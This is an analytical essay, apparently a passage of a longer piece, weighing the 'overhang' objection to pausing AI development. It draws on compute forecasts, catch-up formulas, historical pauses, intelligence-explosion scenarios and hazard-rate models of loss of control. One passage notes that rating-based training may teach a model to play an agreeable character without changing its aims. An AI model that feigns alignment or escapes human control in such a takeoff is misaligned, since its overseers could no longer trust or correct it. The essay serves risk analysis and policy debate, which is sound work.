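Defenders of the objection can reply that sales of existing models would pay for the chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent early that year, which suggests that customers already want more than the industry can supply. Developers have also signed contracts that add capacity over several years, and a one-year pause might end before many of these could be cancelled or renegotiated. It is less certain that sales would pay for more chips throughout a longer pause. Much of the recent demand is for coding and other long tasks that older models did badly, and nobody knows how long sales would keep rising without new models.

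Chips accumulate even if spending stops growing. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million were sold that year. If buyers kept spending at the 2025 level and chips kept improving by 30 per cent a year, the stock would be about 4.5 times as large after three years. If the stock instead kept growing at its 2025 rate, it would be 27 times as large. If spending fell to half its 2025 level, the stock would still be 2.7 times as large. Weaker investment would therefore remove much of the overhang in chips, but only a collapse in spending would remove nearly all of it.

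### Can algorithms improve without larger training runs?

The overhang could also be smaller because algorithmic progress may depend on scaling. If an improvement works only in large models, researchers who cannot train larger ones may get little from it or never find it.

The best evidence that the gains depend on size comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, the researchers removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other studies' estimates for the untested improvements still gave a total gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

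Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extended the trend to 2023 compute budgets, the total gain since 2012 was 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on size: the switch to transformers, and a better rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

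Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the Epoch AI piece notes that they extrapolated their trend across about five orders of magnitude. They did not test better data, and they left out the later stages of training, where developers have recently made many of their gains. The piece adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Its author thinks better data explains this more easily than improvements that depend on size do.

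*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of MIRI, lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimates how much compute the original experiments used. (Matthew Barnett, who wrote about indefinite pauses, is a different person.) A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations if everyone had been limited to the compute OpenAI used for GPT-2, its 2019 model, or to eight H100 chips.

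Among experiments that need a significant number of operations, the number needed has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median experiment of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 operations, a five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Developers could still run it if a pause stopped only training runs larger than those they had already done.

Peter Barnett acknowledges that his figures leave out failed experiments, companies' secret work and much of the later testing at full scale. He also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. A University of Chicago review, summarised in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances did need a lot of compute to develop and validate.

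Discovering a method can take far less compute than getting its full benefit, as happened with the transformer. By Peter Barnett's count, the original experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, yet most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured appeared only in far larger models. During a pause, researchers could find a comparable method, see a modest benefit at the permitted size, and get the rest when the pause ends. Progress would then be slower during the pause, but the later jump would be larger than the table implies. Researchers might also miss such a method because it looks unremarkable in the models they can train, and developers would then need time after the pause to find out which ideas work.

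A halt could also redirect research. Peter Barnett expects that scarce compute would push people towards methods that need less of it. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that automated researchers could test improvements to training data by trial and error. A pause that left existing models in use might therefore do little to slow work on training data.

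Both reasons for doubt lower the estimate in the three-year example. If spending on chips stays flat, the stock grows 4.5 times. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year from data and model design in their small models, or about 3.9 times over three years. This rate can stand in for progress without further scaling, although the people who developed those methods often had much larger models to learn from. Multiplying 4.5 by 3.9 still gives an overhang of about 17 times in effective compute, or 1.2 factors of ten. This is less than a quarter of the low figure in the table.

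## How fast capabilities would rise after the pause

The objection's second premise is that developers would use the overhang quickly when the pause ends, and its third is that this would make takeoff faster or even discontinuous. The evidence on both comes from historical comparisons and a few simple models, and none of it is strong.

### Resuming or catching up

AI Impacts contrasts two simplified models of progress after a pause. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves developers permanently two years behind where they would have been. In the second, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. If catching up took six months after a two-year pause, they would make two and a half years of progress in half a year, which is five times the normal speed. The overhang objection holds only if something close to the second model is true.

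AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. It suggests asking how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute is almost all that matters, and developers could catch up after a pause with one very large training run. If it would have been much worse, developers would also need methods and experience that take years to build up.

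Ho and colleagues estimate that about half of recent progress came from better algorithms. As a rough estimate, then, a developer with many more chips after the pause but the same methods could quickly recover a little under half of the progress it had missed. It could recover more if its researchers had kept improving their methods.

Capabilities are unlikely to catch up fully to where they would have been without a pause, because each generation of models helps developers build the next. Better models attract money and staff and help researchers write code, and their users generate training data. If existing models stay in use during the pause, this help continues but doesn't improve. Developers would therefore end the pause behind in some ways that adding chips can't fix.

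### Pauses in other technologies

If technologies normally caught up after a pause, there should be examples outside AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for such examples that found none.

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries, most of which track the cost and output of a technology over time, and from 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled for an earlier project on sudden progress. A case counted as overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a law or a war, and the later growth came from inputs that had improved during the pause. AI Impacts also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

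The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. The Second World War diverted industry but also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, but progress stopped again before they quite reached the old trend.

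This is a case of overhang, but a small one. The most expensive record-breaking cars have cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and AI Impacts suggests someone might have used a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more. AI companies have far more money and far stronger reasons to hurry, so they would probably be quicker to use whatever had become available.

Other cases fit less well. The performance of optical cables stalled and then jumped back to its trend, much as the overhang argument would predict, but this happened because one new generation of cable needed three technical changes at once. For Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, AI Impacts could not find usable figures on production costs. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

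People usually expect little catch-up after restrictions are lifted, and nuclear power is an example. It was getting steadily cheaper in the United States in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their earlier level. Nobody predicts that repeal would make nuclear power about a million times cheaper, as it would if the old trend had continued unseen.

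AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all. Part of its reasoning is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines, and the rules today are still tighter than before 1974.

The search shows that large overhangs are rare in history, but it is weaker evidence than the number of graphs implies. Most technologies have never had a pause imposed on them from outside while their inputs kept improving, so most of the graphs could not have shown an overhang even if one was possible. AI Impacts doesn't say how many technologies met those conditions and showed no catch-up. Its named examples include only a few that met them, and one of those, the land speed record, showed some catch-up.

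#### Warships between the wars

Readers suggested further cases in comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a forum copy of the article. One reader pointed to the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which nearly stopped the great powers from building battleships. Aircraft designers kept working, and when war came the United States built a fleet of aircraft carriers with planes far better than those of the 1920s. By the reader's figures, the US navy's tonnage rose from about 2 million in 1940 to 11 million in 1945.

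The article then examined naval tonnage in many countries from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. The author decided not to trust the figures after reading a naval historian's blog. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and at some points they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten.

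Even accurate figures would be hard to interpret, because a navy's size depends mostly on how threatened a country feels and how much it spends. The United States built so many carriers because it was at war, so the case is poor evidence that technology catches up by itself. An AI pause might still end in a similar way, since a government that abandoned an agreement in a crisis would probably increase its AI spending at the same time.

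#### Is AI different because compute limits it?

One reader of the original article made the more general objection that most technologies improve only as fast as people do research on them, so nothing accumulates if the research stops. For AI, the limit might instead be compute, which keeps getting cheaper even if no one trains larger models. Another reader noted that in the history of deep learning, the method behind today's models, new hardware often let researchers quickly beat the best existing results by trying algorithms that had needed too much compute to run.

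Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give some support to the idea that compute is the limit on capabilities. They study the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Both this horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the assumptions of their model, this implies that the horizon can grow only in proportion to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they forecast that agents will complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than extrapolating the past trend suggests.

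This supports the objection less than it seems to, because in the same model algorithms improve when developers invest in compute, so a pause that reduced investment would also slow algorithmic progress. The model also rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which several of the more alarming arguments about ending the pause depend on. Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as limited.

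I expect capabilities to partly catch up to where they would have been without the pause. The historical record can't settle the question because compute may be what limits AI progress, but that objection isn't strong enough to justify assuming a full catch-up.

### A formula for catching up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a formula for partial catch-up in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The formula is part of a model of takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything.

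The central quantity is research capacity, the speed of research that a developer's compute can support. It grows more slowly than compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the research speed it can support, so research capacity doubles every year.

Let capacity grow at a rate g, and count time in months from the start of takeoff. Each milestone in capability takes a fixed total of accumulated capacity to reach. By month t, a developer working at full speed has accumulated a total proportional to e^(gt) − 1. If it pauses for d months starting in month z, it forgoes the amount it would have accumulated in those months:

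C = e^(gz)(e^(gd) − 1)

After release it has to make up this amount. A milestone that was due in month t0 therefore arrives in month tp, where

e^(g·tp) = e^(g·t0) + C

Suppose takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and the developer pauses for 12 months at the start. Capacity doubles over the pause, so C = 2 − 1 = 1. Without the pause, takeoff would end in month 18, when capacity would have grown by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83. Adding C gives 3.83, and capacity reaches that multiple of its starting level after 23.2 months. The pause takes up 12 of those months, so takeoff lasts about 11.2 months after the pause.

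The same calculation for other pauses at the start gives:

| Length of pause | Takeoff after release | Delay to the end of takeoff | Speed-up just after release | Speed-up at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | none | none | none |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 4 times | 2.1 times |
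| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months | 8 times | 3.5 times |

Each speed-up is relative to progress at the same level of capability without the pause. The speed-ups are largest just after the pause ends and then shrink, because a developer that never paused would also have had more chips by the time it reached the later milestones.

The last stretch of takeoff is already the fastest, and a pause shortens it further. Without a pause, the second half of Gan's capability scale takes about 2.9 months. After a 12-month pause at the start it takes about 2.1 months, and after a 24-month pause about 1.3. If the developer instead pauses for 12 months at the halfway point, the second half takes about 1.5 months once development resumes. A pause that begins close to dangerous capability levels therefore shortens the critical period more than an equally long pause that begins early.

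#### How far to trust the example

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18-month takeoff is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, and Gan assumed the growth rate of research capacity.

How much a pause shortens takeoff depends a good deal on how long takeoff would otherwise have lasted and how fast research capacity doubles. If takeoff would have lasted 36 months, a 12-month pause would shorten it to about 26 months and a 24-month pause to about 17.5. If takeoff would have lasted 18 months, a 12-month pause would shorten it to 13.6 months with research capacity doubling every two years, or to 8.8 months with it doubling every six months.

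The formula also omits factors that could make the catch-up slower or faster. In the formula, compute grows at the same rate during the pause as before it, although investors might lose interest. Developers restart at full efficiency, with no staff to replace and nothing to relearn about large training runs. Both simplifications make the catch-up look faster than it would be. But all capability research stops during Gan's pause, so no unused algorithms accumulate. If researchers kept finding better methods that they could not apply, takeoff could be quicker than in the table.

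Even so, the example makes the third premise more believable, because more capacity at release is enough to shorten takeoff, even without a technical breakthrough or a reckless developer. For a one-year pause, the effect is moderate.

### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

In Gan's formula, the best model is exactly as capable when the pause ends as it was when the pause began, and capability then climbs continuously along a steeper curve. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

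The formula doesn't support Belrose's main fear, that capabilities would jump. After a 24-month pause, developers would still pass through every intermediate level of capability and could in principle test a model at each one. They would have about a third of the usual time to do it, which is a serious loss. A discontinuity would require something the formula doesn't include.

#### One very large training run

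Developers normally scale up in steps, partly because they cannot afford to do otherwise, but after a pause they could skip some steps. In the cautious three-year example from the previous section, effective compute is 17 times as large when the pause ends. A developer could spread this increase over two or three generations of models or use it all in one training run. On Ho and colleagues' average figures, the model from that single run would be about ten months of normal progress ahead of the last one. In the high three-year case, it would be about four years ahead.

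Such a model would be a jump in capability for its developers, even if it only returned capability to the trend from before the pause. They would have tested nothing between it and the models they had during the pause.

Developers have reasons not to jump straight to a much larger training run after the pause. They would miss the lessons of the smaller runs in between, and a failed run at that scale would waste a great deal of money. A company might still take the risk if it thought its rivals were about to, so the likelihood of such a jump depends heavily on how fiercely companies are competing when the pause ends.

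#### AI researchers on newly available chips

Training a model takes far more compute than running it. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and only about eight to run. A developer that has trained an AI that can do AI research can therefore run a very large number of copies on the same machines.

Astral Codex Ten reproduces an example from Tom Davidson, who built one of the best-known models of AI takeoff. Suppose 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time AI can do the job, the easy discoveries are gone and the next doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But if the developer trained its AI over four months with 10^32 operations, a tenth of the same hardware can run about 100 million copies. Davidson estimates that they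 would complete this next doubling in about a month.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that once AI takes over AI research, software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. That equals six to sixteen years of progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year in effective compute.

A pause would speed up this process if models can already do much of AI research when the pause begins. The chips added during the pause would mostly be serving customers, but their owners could switch them to research as soon as the rules allowed. Progress would still be mathematically continuous, but if years of it happened in a few days, nobody could test the models in between, and the distinction between fast and discontinuous progress would no longer be useful.

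Bottlenecks determine whether any of this is possible. AI research needs experiments, which need chips, and a training run takes weeks or months no matter how many researchers are waiting for it. If the bottlenecks are tight, the first few thousand AI researchers do all the work that doesn't need another experiment, and the other millions sit idle. Davidson's model includes a penalty for this and still usually produces an explosion, but Alexander notes that the explosion disappears under the more conservative default settings.

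#### A new kind of AI

Someone might also discover a design that works much better than deep learning. Alexander associates this expectation with MIRI, whose researchers cite the step from apes to humans as a precedent. A pause doesn't obviously make such a discovery more likely. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that great leaps in design that work with little compute have rarely happened, and that a pause would be a reason to worry more only if it greatly increased the effort to find them. That seems right to me, although a long halt to scaling would push some researchers to look for such designs.

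### The dry tinder argument

The fullest recent statement of the overhang objection concerns "Plan A", which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. In this plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Software progress halts at around the point where AI could take over AI research, but the two countries keep building data centres. One benefit of the extra chips is that developers can make models safer by running larger ones that reason in readable text.

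In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026, Davidson compares building up compute during a pause to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood to study it. If the fire gets loose, it will burn through the city much faster than it would have at the start.

If compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, there would be about 100 times as much by 2033. Slower growth after that would bring it to about 10,000 times the 2030 level by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI, about five times as fast. On that estimate, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as in 2030 if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last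 about two weeks in 2033 and as little as a day in 2040.

Unused algorithms add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms almost immediately. More companies and countries would also become able to violate the agreement as they acquired enough chips and learned enough methods to start an intelligence explosion themselves.

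Forethought concludes that the pause is unstable. If a single secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage, every participant has reason to fear the others and is tempted to move first. Forethought also concludes that if the agreement breaks down openly, the race that follows is faster and more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Plan A answers that each country could destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated.

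*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a milder version of the first conclusion with a separate model. In that model, a country six months behind at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. After 24 months of growing compute, it needs only 5.74 months, so the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond.

#### Why the default risk matters

The argument is strongest for people who are fairly optimistic about what happens without a pause. For someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could add at most one percentage point to the risk.

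Another person might put the risk at 10 per cent and expect no software explosion, because AI researchers would keep running out of compute for their experiments. A pause during which the world's compute grew 100-fold might remove that bottleneck. If the pause then broke down, it could set off an explosion that would otherwise never have happened, and the risk could rise by up to 90 percentage points. Someone who is only modestly worried about AI can therefore be very worried about a pause. The two people could disagree about the plan even if they agreed on every fact about chips.

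#### How far the argument reaches

The largest figures look doubtful to me because they assume that each of four tenfold increases in compute brings the same fivefold gain. With Gan's assumption about research speed, each increase brings only about a 3.2-fold gain. A year-long explosion would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. It would probably take longer than that, because some steps must happen one after another and some experiments take time however many chips are available. But five weeks is still very little time, so the argument holds even if the speedup is considerably smaller than the largest figures.

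The factor of 600 also applies less well to most proposed pauses, which are shorter than Plan A's and would begin sooner. Plan A holds back software for up to ten years, just before an intelligence explosion. On the AI Futures Project's own figures, six months of compute growth would make an explosion about 1.8 times as fast, and a year would make it about three times as fast. These speedups are a real drawback, but they are far smaller than a factor of 600.

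The argument also applies to only one way of pausing. Davidson leans towards reversing Plan A, so that governments stop the growth of compute and let software improve slowly. Less compute would build up during the pause, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and smaller models may reason in ways that people cannot read. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the plan, acknowledges the criticism and suggests studying a version that limits compute instead of algorithms, which it says would probably be easier to enforce.

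### When early spending makes takeoff faster

In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, spending more on training early can make takeoff considerably faster. This complicates the overhang objection, whose proponents often argue that developers should use up the available compute as they go, so that less is left over and the later takeoff is gentler.

In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of training spending, operations per dollar, and software efficiency (capability per operation). Each has limited room to improve, which developers gradually use up, and takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. Developers who reach that level by spending heavily have needed less software progress, so software has more room left to improve when takeoff begins. Software has the most room to improve of the three, and AI researchers can improve it fastest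 because they don't have to build factories first.

A developer that spends more on a larger supercomputer to train its AI can also run more copies of it afterwards. The model assumes that 100 times the spending allows ten times as many copies at the same model-to-hardware proportions, and that each extra copy adds less than the one before.

In the main comparison, developers use up the spending pool three times as fast before takeoff, and the maximum speed of takeoff then roughly doubles, from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. Most of this increase comes from the number of copies, since the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28 without the effect of extra copies. These relative changes matter more than the absolute speeds, which are far too high to take literally. The post presents the speeds as illustrations, with several parameters chosen arbitrarily.

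The result holds only if takeoff comes soon. If takeoff is far enough away that developers would reach the maximum affordable spending anyway, spending early would not change how fast takeoff is. It would just give researchers more time with capable models.

This gives some support to a pause on scaling, because developers who cannot train larger models can still improve their software and use it, which leaves less for AI researchers to discover in a rush. But in the model, a pause on software research makes takeoff faster, for the same reason that early spending does. As in Davidson's work, the dangerous combination is a lot of compute and a lot of software progress still to be made.

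A commenter on the post pointed out that the model assumes a fixed spending pool, although the pool doubles every couple of years as the world produces more AI chips. This strengthens the overhang objection, because the pool would keep growing during a pause. If developers trained on all the accumulated compute as soon as the pause ended, they would start takeoff with a huge supercomputer and a huge number of AI copies, and most of the benefit of the pause could disappear.

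Another commenter questioned all such models, arguing that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only when nobody is controlling it. Governments or companies that had learned to coordinate during a pause might go far more slowly than their chips allowed. Gan's formula and the dry tinder calculation both omit this possibility, since they give the speed of developers who go as fast as they can.

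## Whether the understanding gained outweighs the faster release

A one-year pause would probably shorten takeoff moderately, and a pause of many years could shorten it drastically. The objection's fourth premise is that the shorter takeoff adds more danger than the understanding gained removes. Testing this premise requires measuring both effects on the same scale, usually the hazard rate if the harm is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

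### Adding up the danger

A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly lower than H because the catastrophe can happen only once. The gap grows as H rises, so an H of 1.386 corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent.

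State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. The model could turn against its developers in any month, so the total danger grows with time. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The total danger from these steps grows with how much capability developers add, and may also depend on how fast they add it.

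Suppose developers need ten months to cross some stretch of capability, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a step hazard that adds another 0.02 a month. If they go twice as fast, they take five months, and the accumulated state hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The total hazard then depends on how the step hazard changes with speed.

| | Total state hazard | Total step hazard | H | Probability of catastrophe |
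|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Double speed, monthly step hazard doubles | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Double speed, monthly step hazard triples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Double speed, monthly step hazard quadruples | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 39% |

A faster takeoff can therefore be safer. It is more dangerous only if step hazard grows more than proportionally with speed, and by enough to outweigh the reduction in state hazard.

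In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue for faster technological progress in general by adding up hazard over levels of technology instead of over months. Each level carries a state hazard for as long as civilisation stays there, so moving faster lowers the total. Stopping permanently at a level with any state hazard makes an eventual catastrophe certain. If the danger comes instead from individual experiments, and each carries the same risk however many happen at once, speed makes no difference.

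Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. They also allow for the case in the table's last row, in a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post. If hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth raises the risk from the experiments themselves. Slower growth may then be safer, but zero growth is never safest as long as existing technology poses any danger.

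The basic result is about speeding up everything that affects the hazard, including safety measures. A pause on scaling holds back capability while safety research continues, so the result is not an argument against every pause. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger rises with technology, while safety tools improve over time regardless of technology. In that example, civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if growth is slow enough.

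### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan uses the same accounting to study a pause during which compute keeps growing. He keeps the 18-month takeoff from his catch-up example and adopts another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. He splits the hazard evenly between state and step, and makes it rise so steeply with capability that three quarters of it falls in the last three months of the takeoff.

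Suppose a developer pauses for 12 months at the start and researchers learn nothing about safety, then or later. The first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 0.028. When development resumes, the developer has more compute and passes through the later models faster, as in Gan's catch-up formula, which reduces state hazard by 0.201. Step hazard stays the same because the developer covers the same distance. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 per cent.

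In this case, contrary to the objection, the overhang makes the pause slightly safer because the developer spends more time with a weak model and less with strong ones. By the end of takeoff, the state hazard is about 250 times what it was at the start.

A late pause doesn't have this advantage. Under Gan's formulas, the state hazard is nearly ten times its starting level by month 12.8 of takeoff, and a 12-month pause then adds as much risk as the faster progress afterward removes. Starting the pause any later raises the risk. If takeoff would have lasted 36 months, the break-even point is month 30, and a pause at the start lowers the probability by only 2.3 points.

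The result holds only if state hazard rises with capability. If every model were equally dangerous per month, the pause would only add exposure, because takeoff would still end later than it would without the pause. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors.

His most questionable assumption is that step hazard is exactly proportional to speed, and he says that relaxing it brings back the worry about overhang. After a 12-month pause, development runs between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as it otherwise would at the same capability. If monthly step hazard grew with the square of speed, this faster development would add about 0.29 to the cumulative hazard, more than the net saving of 0.17, so the probability of catastrophe would rise by almost three points instead of falling by nearly five.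 The pause would break even if doubling the speed roughly tripled the monthly step hazard.

Nobody knows how step hazard responds to speed. It would be proportional to speed if each new model carried its own risk, regardless of what developers had learned from the last one. But developers find many faults by using a model for a while, and they can shorten that time only so far. A team that needs eight weeks to find a serious flaw may find it late if the next model arrives in six weeks, and will probably miss it if the next model arrives in one. So proportionality is a tolerable approximation for the modest speed-up after a short pause, but it is hard to believe for the explosion in the dry tinder argument, where developers would go through years of progress in days.

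### What a year of research is worth

People who want a pause until models are understood expect researchers to use the time to study them. Gan's model treats the resulting understanding as a stock of safety knowledge that scales down every later hazard, both state and step, so knowledge that halves the danger of the first AI model also halves the danger of every model after it.

This gives a simple test for one more month of pausing. The month reduces total hazard if the rate at which research reduces later hazard, multiplied by the hazard still to come, is greater than the hazard of standing still for a month. At the start of Gan's takeoff, the first figure is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the second is 0.00235, so the extra month prevents about fifty times as much hazard as it adds. After month 15.9, an extra month adds more hazard than it prevents, because the current model is already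 dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The test leaves out the overhang because it assumes that development resumes at its old pace.

At the rate of 0.086, a month of safety research using the usual 5 per cent of the developer's compute removes about 8 per cent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this rate. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of safety cases could lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. He treated that system as a 12-month pause without compute growth and calculated how productive research would have to be to produce that reduction. The large benefits in his scenario therefore follow from that judgement and are not evidence for it.

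It is more informative to see how the benefits change when research is less productive. The figures below are for a pause of about 12 months that begins at the best time. Compute grows throughout and development resumes at full effort, so the figures include the effect of the faster takeoff. Gan adjusts the hazards so that the probability without a pause is always 75 per cent.

| Productivity of safety research | Fall in probability if freed compute serves customers | Fall in probability if freed compute goes to safety research |
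|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Gan's central value | 6 points | 21 points |
| Half | 8 points | 35 points |
| Central value | 12 points | 55 points |
| One and a half times | 17 points | 66 points |

What developers do during the pause matters at least as much as how productive the research is. A pause devoted to safety, with research only a quarter as productive as Gan supposes, still does better than a pause in which research is at its most productive but the chips just serve customers. A rule that forbids larger training runs but doesn't restrict the freed compute could easily lead developers to use it to serve customers, since that brings in money.

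Gan's figures also give a rough idea of how much risk the faster takeoff adds. The probability of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the developer pauses for safety research and then deliberately returns to its old pace, and 20 per cent if it resumes at full effort. The two pauses start six weeks apart, but that explains very little of the difference. Most of it arises because safety research continues during takeoff, and a faster takeoff leaves less time for it before each stronger model arrives. On these assumptions, the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about sixty percentage points, and the faster takeoff raises it by about five.

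### Lessons from weaker models

Belrose's first argument against a pause, which bears directly on these figures, is that researchers would have only weak models to study. She thinks alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, depends on experiments with capable systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory and toy problems, and most of that work achieved little. MIRI, which led much of it, has admitted that its efforts failed. She thinks language models then allowed real progress, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. She expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because nobody can test them.

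OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports her, since its staff discovered some failures only by using a new model for long tasks. As Gan notes, Amodei also thinks current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

But researchers would keep their current models during a pause. Those models are far more capable than the ones Belrose credited with reviving the field, and researchers have explained only a small part of what happens inside them. Her history is good evidence that researchers need capable models, but weaker evidence that they need a more capable one every few months.

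Belrose's critics also dispute how much progress there has been. Training on people's ratings may teach a model to play a more agreeable character without changing its aims. People worried about misalignment had always expected capable AI to be good at working out what people want, so a model that does this well shouldn't reassure them much. If the critics are right, the work since 2020 is weaker evidence for the benefits of scaling than Belrose thinks, but that doesn't mean researchers would do any better during a pause.

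*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post from August 2023, points out that the case for continuous scaling also depends on lessons carrying over from models that aren't yet dangerous to models that are. If none do, extra time with intermediate models is wasted too. The objector therefore has to hold that lessons still apply after a small increase in capability but apply less after a large one. That position is reasonable, and Gan's model can represent it.

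In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 55 percentage points, or by 42 if half of what researchers know becomes useless between the start and the end of takeoff. If research also becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time to pause moves from the start to about month nine. In a version where development resumes at its old pace, pausing at the better time lowers the probability by only three more points. Fading knowledge makes an early pause less valuable in this model, but much more of it would have to fade before the pause became pointless.

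By a rough count, a 12-month pause at the start gives researchers 12 more months with the first model and, by Gan's catch-up formula, 6.8 fewer months with the later ones. For researchers to end up knowing less at equal effort, as Belrose's argument would need, research on the later models must be more than about 1.8 times as productive per month. If developers move the freed compute into safety research, researchers learn about 2.2 times as fast as usual during the pause, and the threshold rises to about 3.8.

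Ratios like these are quite possible, and Belrose might well expect higher ones. The count also favors long pauses, because it gives the twelfth month with a frozen model as much weight as the first. Researchers will probably learn less each month as they answer the easier questions. This hasn't happened yet with existing models, but it could during a pause of many years.

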